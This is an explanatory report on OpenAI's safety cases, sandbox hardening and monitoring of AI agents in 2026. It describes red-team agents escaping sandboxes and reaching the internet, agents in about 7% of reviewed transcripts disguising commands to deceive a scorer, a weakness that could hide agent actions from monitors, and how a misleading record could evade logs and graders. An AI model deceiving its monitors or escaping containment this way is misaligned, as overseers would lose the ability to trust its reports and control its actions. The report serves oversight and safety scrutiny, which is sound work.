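Combining the three safeguards reduces risk less if their failures are related. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing in a dangerous situation. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 1 case in 1,000. If the other two fail independently but the monitor fails half the time when they both do, the rate rises to 1 in 200. The failures may well be related, because an agent capable enough to escape containment is probably also better at evading a monitor. A convincing safety case would need evidence about how the failures are related as well as about each safeguard alone, and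 that evidence is hard to get for a model nobody has trained yet.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model that meets them could still cause harm when employees or customers use it.

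Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and cut the training environment off from the live internet. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new arrangement as an "offline world". The Tribune quotes the company as saying that its agents had found no path to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, which does not rule out a path that takes more effort.

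By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and may delay training or hold back a model, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Monitoring had expanded a great deal since March, when the published figures covered only coding agents. Over the same period, OpenAI's newest models became harder to monitor through their reasoning, so the monitors did not necessarily catch a larger share of misbehaviour despite the wider coverage.

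### Who checks the monitor

Other models do much of the checking because there is too much for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to analyze about 1,300 long transcripts, so they left much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A model that checks related models may also overlook their violations, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's exercise.

The records may be misleading too. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command in order to deceive the scorer, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if an agent changed what a command does before running it, and the log then accurately recorded the command.

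OpenAI's September guidelines recommend write-once storage for transcripts, which prevents anyone from editing them later. This storage protects an accurate record but doesn't help if the record was misleading from the start. To catch that deception, a monitor needs evidence the agent can't control, such as the network's log of what the agent sent.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, may review decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. Outside review has been narrower. Wijk and colleagues were unpaid, apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs, so they did not test the company's claim that the new monitor would have caught the attack.

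METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal safeguards in a pilot review earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.
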